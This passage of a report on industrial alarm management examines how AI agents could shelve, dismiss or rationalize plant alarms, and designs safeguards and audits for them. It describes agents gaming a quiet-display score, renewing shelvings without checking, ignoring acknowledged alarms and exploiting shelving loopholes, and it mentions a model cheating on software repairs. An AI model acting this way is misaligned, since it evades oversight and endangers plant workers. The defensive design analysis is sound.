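Next the team compares the time available with the time the operator needs. If the operator needs more, the team can move the limit closer to normal operation, though a limit that is too close will produce nuisance alarms from noise.

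Operators use priority to decide which alarm to deal with first. A grid of severity against time to respond determines each alarm's priority, with the most severe and urgent alarms ranked highest. ISA-18.2 recommends that about 80% of alarms be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

An alarm class groups alarms that need the same training, testing, record-keeping or control of changes, and an alarm can belong to several classes. Control Global's *The Sands of Time* gives critical, environmental and quality alarms as examples, along with alarms that count as a layer of protection in a safety analysis. IEC 62682 also has provisions for "highly managed alarms", with separate ones for training, testing, shelving and removal from service. Class may be a better guide than priority to how much freedom an agent should have, because a low-priority alarm can still belong to a class that the plant must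 never silence without approval.

Finally, the team records its decisions, including the likely cause, the consequence, the response and the alarm's settings. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* also lists the basis for the alarm, which a later reviewer most needs when someone asks to remove the alarm.

### A record for a column alarm

The record below is invented. It concerns a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. Steam heats the bottom of the column, and cooling water condenses the vapour at the top. If the cooling weakens, vapour builds up and the pressure rises.

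| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alarm | High pressure at the top of the column |
| Limit | 1.15 bar |
| Likely cause | Partial loss of cooling water |
| Consequence if nobody acts | An interlock shuts off the steam at 1.35 bar, and the column is down for about eight hours |
| Response | Reduce the steam, then start the standby cooling-water pump |
| How to confirm | Second pressure gauge; rising temperature at the top of the column |
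| Time to respond | 10 minutes to the interlock |
| Priority | Medium |
| Class | Production |
| Applies during | Normal running |

With the pressure rising by 0.02 bar a minute, the time to respond is (1.35 − 1.15) / 0.02, or ten minutes. If reducing the steam takes four minutes to stop the rise, somebody has to start reducing it within six minutes.

The ten minutes depend on the cause. If the cooling failed completely and the pressure rose by 0.1 bar a minute, the interlock would trip in two minutes, before the response could work. Emerson notes that teams estimate response times rather than calculate them. An agent should therefore treat the ten minutes as a maximum and escalate sooner if the pressure is rising faster.

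The record also assumes that the interlock works. Emerson advises teams to consider only the direct consequence of an alarm, not several failures at once, because otherwise they will rate far too many alarms as critical. That is sensible for ranking alarms, but if a technician has bypassed the interlock for a test, nothing listed in this record will stop the pressure at 1.35 bar, and "medium" badly understates the danger. An agent that read only the priority would also underestimate the danger, so its version of the record should name the protections that the priority depends on.

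### Who may change the record

Suppose the alarm has sounded 40 times this month, mostly because of noise, and the agent proposes raising the limit to 1.25 bar. Under management of change, the agent can only request this. It must give a reason, which reviewers check against the record before a named person approves the request. An engineer must wait for that approval before changing the control system and the database and informing the operators.

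From 1.25 bar, the pressure would reach the interlock in five minutes. The response takes four, so the operator would have one minute to notice the alarm and decide what to do. The reviewers would probably refuse the change and instead widen the deadband or have someone look at the transmitter. They can check this quickly because the original team recorded the time to respond.

Sands wants every alarm system to have a "guardian", ideally in the operations group, who helps approve each new or modified alarm, because plants easily return to old practices. The tools can be simple. Spartan Controls' *CSV Accelerated Alarm Management Through AgileOps Integration* describes a site where a central database is the "source of truth" and staff use a spreadsheet and electronic signatures to initiate, review and approve each change.

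An agent's permissions need to support the procedure. Its account should be able to read the database but not change it or the limits in the control system. Regularly comparing live settings with the database can catch changes made by another route.

Management of change makes it harder to alter a record casually, but it doesn't ensure a good review. DuPont's managers put the disc alarm at Belle through the same kind of procedure and approved a poor design.

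### Extra fields for an agent

An ordinary record describes how a person should respond but leaves much to common sense, such as recognizing an obviously wrong reading. An agent would need more of this written down. The fields below are a proposal, and no standard or product appears to contain all of them.

| Proposed field | Entry for the column alarm |
|---|---|
| May the agent shelve it? | Only with the evidence below, and never while the interlock is bypassed |
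| For how long? | 30 minutes |
| Evidence that the alarm is a nuisance | The second gauge reads below 1.10 bar and the top temperature is steady, with both readings less than a minute old |
| What does not count as evidence | Earlier false alarms, earlier dismissals, or a reading that is missing |
| Who must approve | The shift supervisor, for a second shelving in one shift; the guardian and review team, for any change to this record |
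| If the agent neither responds nor supplies the evidence | The alarm system calls the supervisor after two minutes |

Several of these have precedents. Emerson's procedure and Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* already have the team document a way to confirm each alarm. The proposal adds a separate item, what would show that an alarm is false. AIDA's instructions included a similar rule against treating an empty search as proof. IEC already has separate provisions for shelving highly managed alarms, so the right to shelve depends on the alarm.

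The nearest proposal for agents comes from *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model as a constrained planner that suggests ways to recover from a fault. An external validator, based on rules or a simulation, checks every suggestion before it reaches the plant. Alhazmi similarly gave the model a fixed set of actions and screened each one. Both schemes limit what an agent does to the plant, but neither covers an agent that does nothing about a real alarm, because it proposes no action to check.

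Permissions cannot prevent that case, so the last field in the table is meant to cover it. With a two-minute limit, an agent that acknowledged the alarm and then did nothing would trigger a call to the supervisor, who would still have four minutes to start reducing the steam.

Software outside the model should enforce these fields where it can. The alarm server could reject a shelving command unless the two readings met the condition, whatever the agent had concluded. Putting the fields in the agent's instructions would be easier but weaker, since stricter instructions only modestly reduced GPT-5's cheating on software repairs. Even enforced rules helped some models much more than others in *OperAItor*.

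### Which judgment the record replaces

In the earlier learning example, the agent decided whether to investigate by weighing the probability that the alarm was real, the loss from missing a real one, and the effort of checking. Under rationalization, the agent no longer estimates that loss. People who know what happens at 1.35 bar have already decided that the alarm deserves a response, and the agent applies their judgment instead of its own. Forty false alarms do not change the consequences of reaching that pressure, so the agent still responds to the next alarm.

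Emerson calls pondering the probability of an alarm "generally a waste of time" and tells teams to accept that it can happen and move on, unless it is truly impossible. The decision that an alarm matters therefore never depended on how often the alarm is real, so a run of false alarms gives the agent no reason to revise that decision.

But the agent still has to deal with false alarms. The disc alarm at Belle would probably have passed all five of Emerson's tests. A burst disc is abnormal, it can release a flammable gas, and an operator can replace it before restarting the unit. The alarm was justified, but its hardware was bad. A review team can decide that a condition deserves an alarm, but it cannot know months in advance whether a particular transmitter reading will be correct.

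The evidence field is meant to constrain that remaining judgment. The agent may conclude that this particular alarm is false, but only from current readings that the team chose beforehand. A reviewer can check the conclusion later because the plant's history will contain the same readings. Such a conclusion is much easier to audit than one based on an agent's general sense that a transmitter is noisy.

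The rule will sometimes waste effort. If an alarm is real once in 10,000 times and each check means sending a technician up the column, investigating every one may not be worthwhile. The review team should then repair or replace the instrument, or write an easier check into the record. Letting the agent lower its own standards would save the same effort, but nobody would know it had done so.

### Alarms with no record

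All this depends on the record existing. According to IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), existing plants have a list of alarms, but it is often unclear how anyone decided to include a particular alarm. ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) warns that the basis for existing settings may be poorly documented or undocumented. Emerson describes an oil sands producer that ran two plants, with 43,000 hard-wired inputs and outputs, without an alarm management database.

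Filling the gap can take years. A refinery complex can have 250,000 alarms, according to *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices" in Alarm Management* (Hewitt and Andow, 2009). One team at a chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, reviewed about 9,000 in six months. At that pace, the refinery's alarms would take one team almost 14 years.

Many sites therefore fix only their "bad actors", the alarms that repeat most often. The IChemE Safety Centre considers this acceptable for an existing plant whose alarm system is otherwise performing well. It gives human operators the most relief for the least work. Starting with the most frequent alarms suits an agent poorly, because a gas detector that has alarmed twice in ten years would never reach the top of the list, and the agent would have no guidance if it alarmed again. A site planning to use an agent would do better to start with the alarms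 that have the worst consequences if ignored.

Until that work is finished, the safest rule is that the agent may not shelve or dismiss any alarm that has no record in the master alarm database, and must pass it to a person instead. On a badly documented system, that might be most of the alarms. The agent would then save the operator very little work, which perhaps suggests that the plant isn't ready for an agent.

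### Records that no longer match the plant

A record can also become wrong after the team approves it. The chemical company Covestro needed 12,903 changes in one control system after a rationalization, according to slides on Emerson Exchange 365. It could make some of them while the plant was running, but the rest had to wait for a shutdown, which came every 18 months in some areas and less than once every five years in others. Until a change is made, the database may give one limit while the control system uses another.

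If the column's limit is recorded as 1.15 bar but the live limit is still 1.25, an agent that relies on the record will calculate that it has ten minutes when it has five. It should work out the time from the actual pressure and report the mismatch.

A new plant's records are up to date, but the team wrote them without any operating history. ISA's report suggests relying on operators from comparable plants and says some alarms may need a second rationalization after start-up. Plants could reasonably wait until then to let an agent shelve alarms.

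### New plant states

Most alarms make sense only in some conditions. The Pryor Trust drillers were pulling pipe out of the well with alarm limits meant for drilling, and they turned all the alarms off. Engineers address this problem with dynamic rationalization, in which the team also asks when each alarm should apply and writes logic to detect the plant's state.

Emerson's example is a steam generator heated by a hot process stream. The logic treats the generator as running if at least two of three flows (the hot stream, the feedwater and the steam) are above their thresholds. Otherwise it treats the generator as shut down and suppresses the alarms for low steam pressure, low water level and low flow. The high-pressure and high-level alarms stay enabled, because neither condition should occur in an idle generator.

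Requiring two of the three flows to be low protects against one faulty meter, but the logic could still suppress the alarm during a real fault. If the feedwater failed while the hot stream kept flowing, the water would boil away and the steam flow would eventually drop too. With two flows low, the logic as described would treat the generator as shut down and suppress the low-level alarm. The alarm should have sounded before that point, but it could disappear from the screen while the danger remained. An agent that followed the database exactly would accept the suppression as approved.

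Some states will not be in the database, such as the first run at half capacity or with a temporary pump. The column's record applies only during normal running, so in any other state the agent should treat the alarm as having no record. Although a capable model could probably guess well what the team would have wanted, it would then be making the judgment itself, in the conditions where the plant has the least experience.

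### Floods

Rationalization covers alarms one at a time, so their records can conflict during an alarm flood. The recorded response to the column's high-pressure alarm is to reduce steam, while the response to a low-temperature alarm at the bottom of the same column might be to increase it. Each response is right on its own, but an agent that carried out both would accomplish nothing.

Hewitt and Andow examined 37 operator consoles at companies belonging to an industry research consortium, using 90 months of data in total. The average alarm rates could meet EEMUA's targets, and the presentation credits EEMUA's guidance with most of the recent improvement in normal operation. But every console had at least one flood of ten or more alarms in ten minutes, and 60% had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100. The peak rate was not closely related to how thoroughly a site had rationalized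 its alarms.

*The Connection of Peak Alarm Rates to Plant Incidents* (2012) also states that a static rationalization, one without plant states, can lower the average alarm rate without helping the operator in a flood. Emerson, which sells software for dynamic alarm management, claims that only this approach has proved able to control floods. In Emerson's *Covestro reduces alarm floods with DeltaV AgileOps*, an engineer at the Baytown, Texas, site of Covestro, a customer, says that floods shrank from more than 130 alarms to between 30 and 40, and that time in flood fell from 10% of each month to 1%. That still leaves about seven hours a month in which an agent would have to decide which record came first.

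### Before and after at three sites

Most of the evidence for rationalization comes from accounts like Covestro's. The most detailed is by Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, three engineers at the chemical company Solvay, who worked with several vendors on the Pasadena plant. The plant opened in 2015, and operators soon had three or four pages of stale alarms on their screens. Most alarms had the highest priority by default. Staff had left the horn disabled since commissioning because it sounded so often, and they sometimes failed to notice when utility equipment shut down.

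After the rationalization, the alarm load was 84% lower, and only 10 to 12 alarms were active at a time. The plant turned the horn back on. According to the engineers, operators now notice utility upsets quickly and pay more attention to alarms. The review also found faulty transmitters and other equipment problems that the excess alarms had presumably been hiding.

The horn is the most convincing part of this account. The drillers at Pryor Trust had turned off a system full of irrelevant alarms, while the operators here went back to using an alarm system after somebody removed the irrelevant ones. Chemical Engineering Progress (2017) similarly describes the aim of rationalization as getting operators to believe that every alarm is valid and needs a response.

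The Rompetrol refinery in Romania achieved an even larger reduction, from more than two million alarms a month to fewer than 50,000, according to Emerson (2026), which supplied the software. That is at most about 12 alarms every ten minutes for the whole site, which meets EEMUA's guideline of one per operator if at least 12 operators share the alarms evenly.

None of these accounts includes a comparison site, and companies have little reason to write about plants where rationalization failed. Solvay also redesigned its displays, trained its staff and added logic that switches alarms off when they don't apply, so the review may explain only part of the improvement.

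A larger weakness is that all three sites measure success mainly by how many alarms or floods they eliminated. By that measure, deleting every alarm would count as a 100% reduction. To show that the removed alarms were unnecessary, a site would have to count the later faults that those alarms would have caught, and none of the three accounts reports this. Abonyi and colleagues warn that measuring only the number of alarms can lead to removing too many, and they compared the quality of the alarms on a refinery's alkylation unit before and after rationalization.

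The IChemE Safety Centre suggests applying the proposed changes to the past month or year of alarms to see how performance would have improved. With fairly little work, a site could run the same replay on its known incidents and count how many would have lost their first warning. Rompetrol checked its changes against plant data, including data from start-ups and disturbances. But before the project it kept only four or five days of alarm history, and even the nearly two months it keeps now would contain few serious faults.

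### When an agent writes the record

Rationalization is slow and tedious, which makes it an obvious job for AI. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants, with a launch due in the autumn and 28 more agents planned. One of them, the Ovation Alarm Insight Agent, summarizes alarm floods for operators. It also finds chattering, stale and duplicate alarms and prepares "evidence-backed rationalization packages" for engineers to review, according to Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Alarm Insight Agent*. The agent leaves the existing alarm display unchanged, and Emerson says its agents act only with human approval.

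The patent application *Artificial Intelligence Alarm Management* (European Patent Office, 2022) describes an AI engine that models the process, evaluates alarms against the site's alarm philosophy and fills in the master alarm database automatically. If nobody reviewed those entries properly, the database could no longer limit an agent in the way described above, because the agent would be following another model's judgments.

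Emerson has long offered to have its own engineers draft the records. They can draft 80 to 100 control modules a day, each covering one measured variable. The plant's team then approves, rejects or modifies about 300 a day, which allows 96 seconds per module in an eight-hour day. The Pasadena team may have gone faster. It met twice a month for at most 5.5 hours each time and covered 9,000 alarms in six months, or about 26 seconds per alarm, unless members did much of the work between meetings. Much of this speed is legitimate, since a team can settle one compressor alarm and copy the decision to twenty others. Still, human review was often brief before any AI was involved.

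An agent could draft thousands of records overnight, leaving review as the only slow step. Reviewers would be under pressure to speed up, and they would see the evidence the agent had selected. This evidence is usually enough for a chattering or duplicate alarm, because the log shows the repetition directly. It is not enough for an alarm that operators never act on, because they may be wrong to ignore it, as they were at Belle.

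How much review a draft gets should therefore depend on what it would change. Widening the deadband on a chattering alarm needs one engineer and a replay of past data. Proposals to delete an alarm, raise its high limit or let an agent shelve it should go to the full team, including operators. For these proposals, the team could write down the consequence and the time to respond before seeing the agent's version, so that its assessment is independent.

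The drafting agent should also not handle the alarms. Emerson wants a facilitator with no responsibility for the area under review, and the same reasoning applies here. An agent scored on how quiet the display is could improve its score by proposing deletions through the proper channels. The results in *OperAItor* suggest that a second copy of the same model would also be a poor reviewer.

A plant can measure whether its reviewers are catching errors. Suppose that 90 of 9,000 drafts would wrongly delete a needed alarm. Reviewers who caught 80% of them would let 18 through, while reviewers who mostly clicked "approve" might let through nearly all 90. The plant could mix 50 deliberately wrong drafts into the pile, count how many the reviewers reject, and remove the rest before anyone puts them into the control system. No vendor appears to have published this rejection rate for an agent's drafts.

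## Shelving with a time limit

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 now require control systems to offer shelving, according to exida's *The Alarm Shelving eBook*. Shelving normally ends automatically, which already provides one safeguard against an agent that shelves the wrong alarm. The time limit is meant to keep people from forgetting an alarm they have silenced. An agent is unlikely to forget, but it can renew a shelving as easily as it started one.

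### How an operator shelves an alarm

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), a guide for offshore installations, treats shelving as a "last resort" for nuisance alarms that filters and automatic suppression have missed. Before shelving an alarm, the system should prompt for the person responsible, the reason and the duration. Operators can easily change non-critical alarms but need special authorization to change critical ones. A site could therefore prevent an agent from shelving any alarm in a given class, such as gas alarms, by never giving the agent's account that authorization.

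The maximum shelving time varies widely between products. Rockwell Automation's *Shelve Alarm dialog box* gives a default maximum of 480 minutes, and the comment explaining the reason is optional. Rubicon Water's *Configuring Alarm Shelving* gives a default maximum of 100 minutes. Schneider Electric's *Shelve and Unshelve Alarms* describes shelving alarms for minutes, hours or days, and shelving several at once.

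Most of these periods are far longer than the time an operator has to respond to a real alarm. The vessel in the earlier example takes 20 minutes to go from its high-pressure alarm to its interlock, and eight hours is 24 times as long. If the outlet valve sticks soon after someone shelves the alarm, the interlock will trip long before the shelving expires. A time limit keeps a mistake from lasting for weeks, but something else has to protect the vessel until the alarm returns.

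Siemens says a system that supports shelving must also display a list of all shelved alarms, and recommends clearing those alarms from the active list and the process graphics. Under the Norwegian guide, an active shelved alarm would stay visible on the process display, but less conspicuously. That seems better if an agent is doing the shelving, because a supervisor glancing at the display would still see, for example, that a vessel's pressure is high.

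The list of shelved alarms matters most when the shift changes. If an operator shelves an alarm for eight hours at 04:00 and goes home at 06:00, the alarm stays silent for another six hours under a crew that didn't shelve it. Siemens notes that the operator who came on shift before the Texas City refinery explosion, which killed 15 people, had only a three-line logbook entry to go by.

Under Seqwater's *Alarm and Event Management* (2024), the standard of an Australian water utility, operators shelve an alarm by putting the faulty equipment into a "Disable" mode. The alarm then appears on a page of disabled alarms. The standard's instructions on shelving set no time limit, but staff must review out-of-service alarms at the start of every shift and decide each week whether the disabled ones should stay that way. If an alarm will be out of service for more than a week, they consider whether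 the plant needs a substitute. These reviews could work as well as an automatic return, provided that staff do them.

"Disable" has a riskier meaning in the City of Tulsa's *Alarm Standards* (2022), where the system still records a silenced alarm in its history but not a disabled one. An agent working under that standard should never have permission to disable alarms.

### What happens when the time runs out

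A shelved alarm can return quietly. According to AVEVA's *Unshelve alarms during runtime* (2024), it reappears in the active list in the state it had when the operator shelved it. An alarm the operator had already acknowledged would presumably return acknowledged, and ISA-18.2 recommends that acknowledged alarms neither sound nor blink.

If the condition clears while the alarm is shelved, there may be no sign of it when the shelving ends. VTScada's *Shelve Alarms* explains that an alarm which returns to normal while shelved no longer needs acknowledgement, because the software treats it as "fully dealt with". That is reasonable for a noisy sensor, but a pressure that rose to 11.9 bar overnight and fell again would be treated the same way. A safer design would show how often the alarm condition occurred during the shelving and the most extreme reading.

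OPC Foundation's *5.8.17.1 Overview* also defines one-shot shelving, which ends when the alarm condition clears. It suits a tank that is out of use, whose low-level alarm stays on for weeks. When the tank fills again, the shelving ends, and the next low level will raise the alarm. But if a fault persists, one-shot shelving keeps the alarm silent until the fault is gone. The specification lets a system set a maximum shelving time, and a plant should set one before it gives an agent this command.

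If the alarm software restarts and can't determine whether an alarm was shelved, the specification requires it to treat the alarm as unshelved. This may cause an unnecessary alarm, but that is safer than suppressing one that should sound.

### Silences in software monitoring

Software teams have a close equivalent called a silence. It is a feature of Alertmanager, the part of the widely used open-source monitoring system Prometheus that sends alerts to the people on call. A silence mutes every alert that matches a description, such as "severity: warning", for a set time. AWS's *Silencing alert notifications for Prometheus data sources* explains that a silence stops only the notifications.

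Silences have looser limits than shelved alarms do in most plants. Grafana's *Configure silences*, from another monitoring product, sets no maximum duration. Silences can also be very broad. Mirantis' *Silence alerts* includes a script that creates four two-hour silences, one for each severity from warning to critical, with the comment "silence them all".

Some users regard expiry as a defect. The Tor Project, which runs an anonymity network, lists it as an "issue" with Prometheus in its internal documentation and recommends a program called kthxbye to work around it. Every minute, kthxbye looks for silences that are about to expire and extends those whose alerts are still firing, but only if the silence's comment starts with an agreed prefix. Administrators can set an optional limit on a silence's total duration.

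The program has a sensible purpose. An engineer who is already fixing a fault shouldn't have to guess how long the repair will take, and a silence that is too long may hide the next fault. But the program can't detect whether anyone is still working on the problem. If the engineer gives up or goes on holiday, the silence lasts as long as the fault does.

Other users want silences to end sooner. In *How to have alerts “unsilence” when they resolve and reopen?*, the user pvnick asks for alerts to come back if the problem goes away and then recurs. In *Expire silence while alert became resolved* (2020), a Prometheus user suggests a program that flags or ends any silence that has covered no alerts for about six hours. Giant Swarm's *Silence, please! Why and how we silence alerts* describes a company with almost 200 server clusters that keeps its silences as files on GitHub, a site for sharing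 and reviewing code, to track them and manage their expiry.

These cases show that people automate renewal when expiry annoys them, but not how often. There is even less evidence from plants, where manuals describe what the software permits and standards describe what operators should do. The Norwegian guide recommends looking for frequently shelved alarms as a sign of nuisance, which suggests that operators shelve the same alarm repeatedly. No published study appears to have counted how often they renew a shelving, or how many shelved alarms turned out to be real.

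### Fifteen expiries in five days

Expiry could help with one-sided feedback. An agent that has stopped investigating an alarm has no reason of its own to start again, but expiry brings the alarm back at a time the agent did not choose. If the plant requires a check each time the alarm returns, the agent gets information it would not have looked for.

With an eight-hour limit, the shelving of an alarm kept shelved for five days expires 15 times. The leak at DuPont Belle lasted about five days. Suppose a lasting fault begins at a random moment while the alarm is shelved, and any proper check would find it. The table shows how much depends on how often the agent makes a proper check when the shelving expires.

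| Expiries with a real check | Average delay before someone finds the fault | Chance that 15 expiries pass with no check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 hours | 0% |
| One in two | 12 hours | 0.003% |
| One in five | 36 hours | 3.5% |
| One in twenty | 156 hours | 46% |
| None | Never | 100% |

Even occasional checks are much better than none, provided they can detect a change. Fifteen readings of a gauge stuck at 8 bar give no more information than one.

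Expiry is less useful against a fault that comes and goes. If one alarm in 200 is real and the agent investigates one alarm at each expiry, it makes three checks a day and takes about 67 days on average to find a real one. Expiry also doesn't stop an agent from dismissing alarms by acknowledging and ignoring them, because those alarms are never shelved. A plant could set a similar time limit on dismissals by requiring an independent check after an agent has been dismissing the same alarm for eight hours.

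### How an agent could renew without looking

To keep an alarm silent for five days, an agent needs one shelving and 14 renewals, which it could schedule in advance. The plant would record 15 authorized shelvings, none longer than eight hours, and still meet ISA's target of no alarms suppressed outside approved methods.

The agent might renew the shelving on a noisy transmitter because a note from an earlier shift told it to, not because it was trying to hide anything. Robust Perception shows that a few lines of Python can create a silence in Alertmanager.

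People also extend time limits. Under a draft policy at Jefferson Lab (2013), a particle accelerator laboratory, staff who bypass an interlock must remove the entry by a set date or, if necessary, change the date before it passes. But when people work eight-hour shifts, an eight-hour shelving always expires on somebody else's shift, and that person may well ask why the alarm was shelved. An agent that works around the clock would handle all 15 expiries itself, so the plant would lose this second opinion without changing any of its rules.

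Some limits are also easy to get around. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* explains that extensions count from the first shelving, so an operator can't exceed the maximum by adding minutes, but it tells operators who need longer to unshelve the alarm and shelve it again. The OPC Foundation's specification allows an alarm to move from timed to one-shot shelving and back without becoming unshelved, and each move sets a new end time. Unless the vendor blocks this, an agent could alternate between the two to keep the alarm shelved for as long as the condition persists.

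### Five rules and what they cost

The simplest rule is a cap on renewals. Two renewals would allow an alarm to be shelved for 24 hours, after which it stays on until someone deals with the cause. The system should count the total hours shelved over the past week. Otherwise, the agent could unshelve the alarm for a second and restart the count. *Doberman* (2026), which describes control software for laboratory experiments, has a related safeguard: an alarm escalates if it keeps sending messages without clearing. A cap may run out before a fault can be repaired, since a broken transmitter may have to wait a week for a part. If the transmitter chatters three times a minute, it will raise 1,440 alarms in one shift. The plant then needs to formally take the alarm out of service, with a substitute alarm if the condition is dangerous.

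Requiring a new reason for each renewal would probably do little by itself, because a language model can write 14 different explanations of the same frozen gauge. Each renewal should require new evidence, such as a reading the agent took from another instrument after the last expiry. A fresh timestamp isn't enough, since a frozen gauge may keep sending the same number with the current time. Some alarms have no second instrument, so a technician has to go and look. At half an hour a visit, 14 renewals for one alarm would take the technician seven hours.

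Requiring a different approver for renewals after the first would restore some of what the change of shift used to provide. The approver should be a person, since a second copy of the same model may well repeat the agent's mistakes. But if the agent keeps 20 alarms shelved for five days, 13 renewals of each would need approval, or 260 in all. That is about 17 per shift, and a busy supervisor may start approving them unread. The rule works best with a cap, which keeps the number of requests small.

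If an agent learns to shelve alarms it shouldn't, a limit on how many it can shelve at once keeps the problem from spreading across the plant. With a limit of ten, a supervisor can read the whole list at handover. The limit has to apply to alarms rather than commands, because the script in the Mirantis manual silences nearly everything with only four commands. However, the agent might shelve the ten noisiest alarms, whether or not they are the safest to hide, and dismiss the rest. The limit would also leave most alarms on the operator's screen during an alarm flood like the one at the Shandong power unit.

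The most useful rule is probably to return an alarm to service automatically when a related measurement moves, because this can happen before the interlock trips. For the vessel, an engineer could end the shelving whenever a second pressure gauge reads above 9 bar. At 0.1 bar a minute, the alarm would be back in service ten minutes before the pressure reached its 10-bar limit, and the operator would have the full 15 minutes to decide and act. The shelving should also end if the second gauge fails. The Norwegian guide applies the same principle to automatic suppression, which must not depend on an untrustworthy signal. The main work is choosing a suitable measurement for every alarm that an agent may shelve. Even then, a gauge frozen at 8 bar would defeat the rule unless the system detected that the reading had stopped changing.

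Returning alarms can also make a flood worse. If an agent has shelved 20 alarms at different times, an eight-hour limit brings back an average of 2.5 an hour, so a half-hour flood would include only one or two. If it shelved all 20 together, they would return together and could cause a flood, unless their end times were spread out. Alarms on related measurements are harder to manage, because an upset moves many of those measurements at once and could bring back a dozen shelved alarms when the operator is busiest. Some of those alarms may explain the upset. During a flood, a plant could hold returning low-priority alarms for up to ten minutes and show the others immediately. The alarm system should determine when a flood has started by counting alarms, because an agent that could declare a flood would have another way to postpone the return of shelved alarms.

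## Audits of what an agent has silenced

An agent that renewed an alarm's shelving 14 times without looking at the alarm might have followed every rule, and each log entry would look correct. To find the problem, someone would have to go back and check whether the alarm had been real. American law requires pipeline companies to do some of this checking, but existing practice focuses on suppressed alarms and mostly omits dismissed ones.

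### Monitoring and audit

In routine monitoring, software counts the alarms per hour, lists the shelved ones and flags those that chatter, and the people who run the plant review the results every day or week. Less often, someone who doesn't run the alarm system audits it, checking whether the counts are right and whether people and agents follow the site's procedures.

The vessel's high-pressure alarm would appear quiet in monitoring whether the pressure had stayed low or someone had raised the limit to 11.5 bar, so an audit should check which of these happened.

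| What the auditor checks | How | What it might turn up on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Live settings | Compare limits, deadbands and delays with the master alarm database | The live limit is 11.5 bar and the database gives 10 |
| Silenced alarms | Add up the hours each alarm spent shelved, suppressed or out of service | Fifteen shelvings of eight hours each, back to back |
| Unauthorized changes | Match each change in the control system's log to an approved request | The agent's account widened a deadband at 02:40 with no request |
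| Procedures | Follow a few cases from start to finish | A supervisor approved 17 renewals in one minute |

An ordinary program can make the first three comparisons every night, which is worth doing if an agent can make hundreds of changes between audits. A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, because an approved change may be waiting for a shutdown, as many were at Covestro. A person has to check procedures by reading the cases and asking questions.

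An agent that acknowledges a real alarm and does nothing would pass the first three checks, and probably the fourth unless the auditor picked that case. The nuisance-alarm audit that the CSB asked DuPont to do after the Belle leak came closer to catching this, because it covered alarms that operators might have stopped believing. For an agent, the auditor also needs to re-examine a sample of the alarms the agent dismissed.

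### What American pipeline companies must check

The strongest legal model is probably a pair of American rules, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas pipelines and 49 CFR 195.446 for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, created both in *Pipeline Safety* (2009). They apply to control rooms that use SCADA, software that gathers readings from along the pipeline and lets a controller operate it remotely. Each company must have a written alarm management plan.

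The duties below follow eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, the liquid rule as it stood in August 2026. The gas rule has the same monthly and yearly intervals, and Louisiana Administrative Code's *La. Admin. Code tit. 43 § XIII-2731* repeats the gas rule's yearly intervals in state law. The liquid rule also requires checking alarm limits whenever someone calibrates or changes an instrument, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Control Room Management Regulations Require Structured Management Approach* (2010).

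| Duty | Interval |
|---|---|
| Identify points affecting safety that have been off scan, had alarms inhibited, generated false alarms, or had forced or manual values for longer than the work required | At least once each calendar month |
| Verify the limits and descriptions of safety-related alarms | At least once each calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months; for liquids, also when an associated instrument is calibrated or changed |
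| Review whether the alarm management plan is effective | At least once each calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months |
| Monitor controllers' workload, so that they have time to analyze alarms and react | At least once each calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months |
| Correct the deficiencies found | No interval given |

A point is off scan when the system has stopped reading it. A forced value is a number someone enters in place of the live reading. If someone forced the vessel's pressure to 8 bar, the alarm would stay enabled with its limit at 10 bar but would never sound. An auditor who looked only at limits and shelved alarms would miss this.

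The monthly duty covers false alarms as well as silenced ones. Under a rule like this, the disc alarm at Belle should have appeared on a list well before the leak. The company would then have had to correct the problem and keep records to show an inspector. *Control Room Management* (Herrin, 2016), a presentation from the Texas regulator, advises that the monthly analysis include a process for correcting faults and returning points to service.

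The intervals allow longer gaps than they seem to. A company that checked on 1 March and again on 30 April would have met the monthly duty with 60 days between checks. One that verified an alarm limit on 10 January 2026 could wait until 10 April 2027 to verify it again. Even a check every 30 days would have only about a one-in-six chance of falling within a five-day leak like Belle's. An agent could silence many alarms between checks, so a plant that uses one should probably run the monthly check at least weekly.

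The rule also doesn't mention dismissals. If an agent marks an alarm as false, the alarm should appear in the next monthly review, where a person can question the agent's judgment. But if the agent acknowledges the alarm and does nothing more, none of the listed categories would bring it to anyone's attention.

### What governments ask of AI in control rooms

The pipeline rules don't mention AI. The most specific official advice on it is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

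Its firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Deciding that a vessel's high-pressure alarm is false looks like a safety decision, so a plant that followed the guidance would let a language model recommend dismissing the alarm but leave the decision to a person or a conventional system.

Several of the other recommendations would help an auditor. CISA advises plants to log the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Without a separate identity, an agent using the supervisor's account could shelve 15 alarms and the log would attribute them to the supervisor. CISA also advises plants to know what rates of false positives and false negatives to expect, and to set thresholds at which they go back to a system without AI. It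 recommends regular reviews but leaves the interval to the plant.

The European Union's AI Act will impose legal duties on high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. Refineries and chemical works are not among the listed sectors, so the agent watching the vessel might fall outside the Act unless it belongs to a regulated product.

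Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The maker determines that purpose, and a system intended only for automation or convenience doesn't qualify, so a vendor might describe an alarm agent as a way to reduce workload. But a component also counts if its failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover an agent that can silence a gas alarm, however the vendor describes it.

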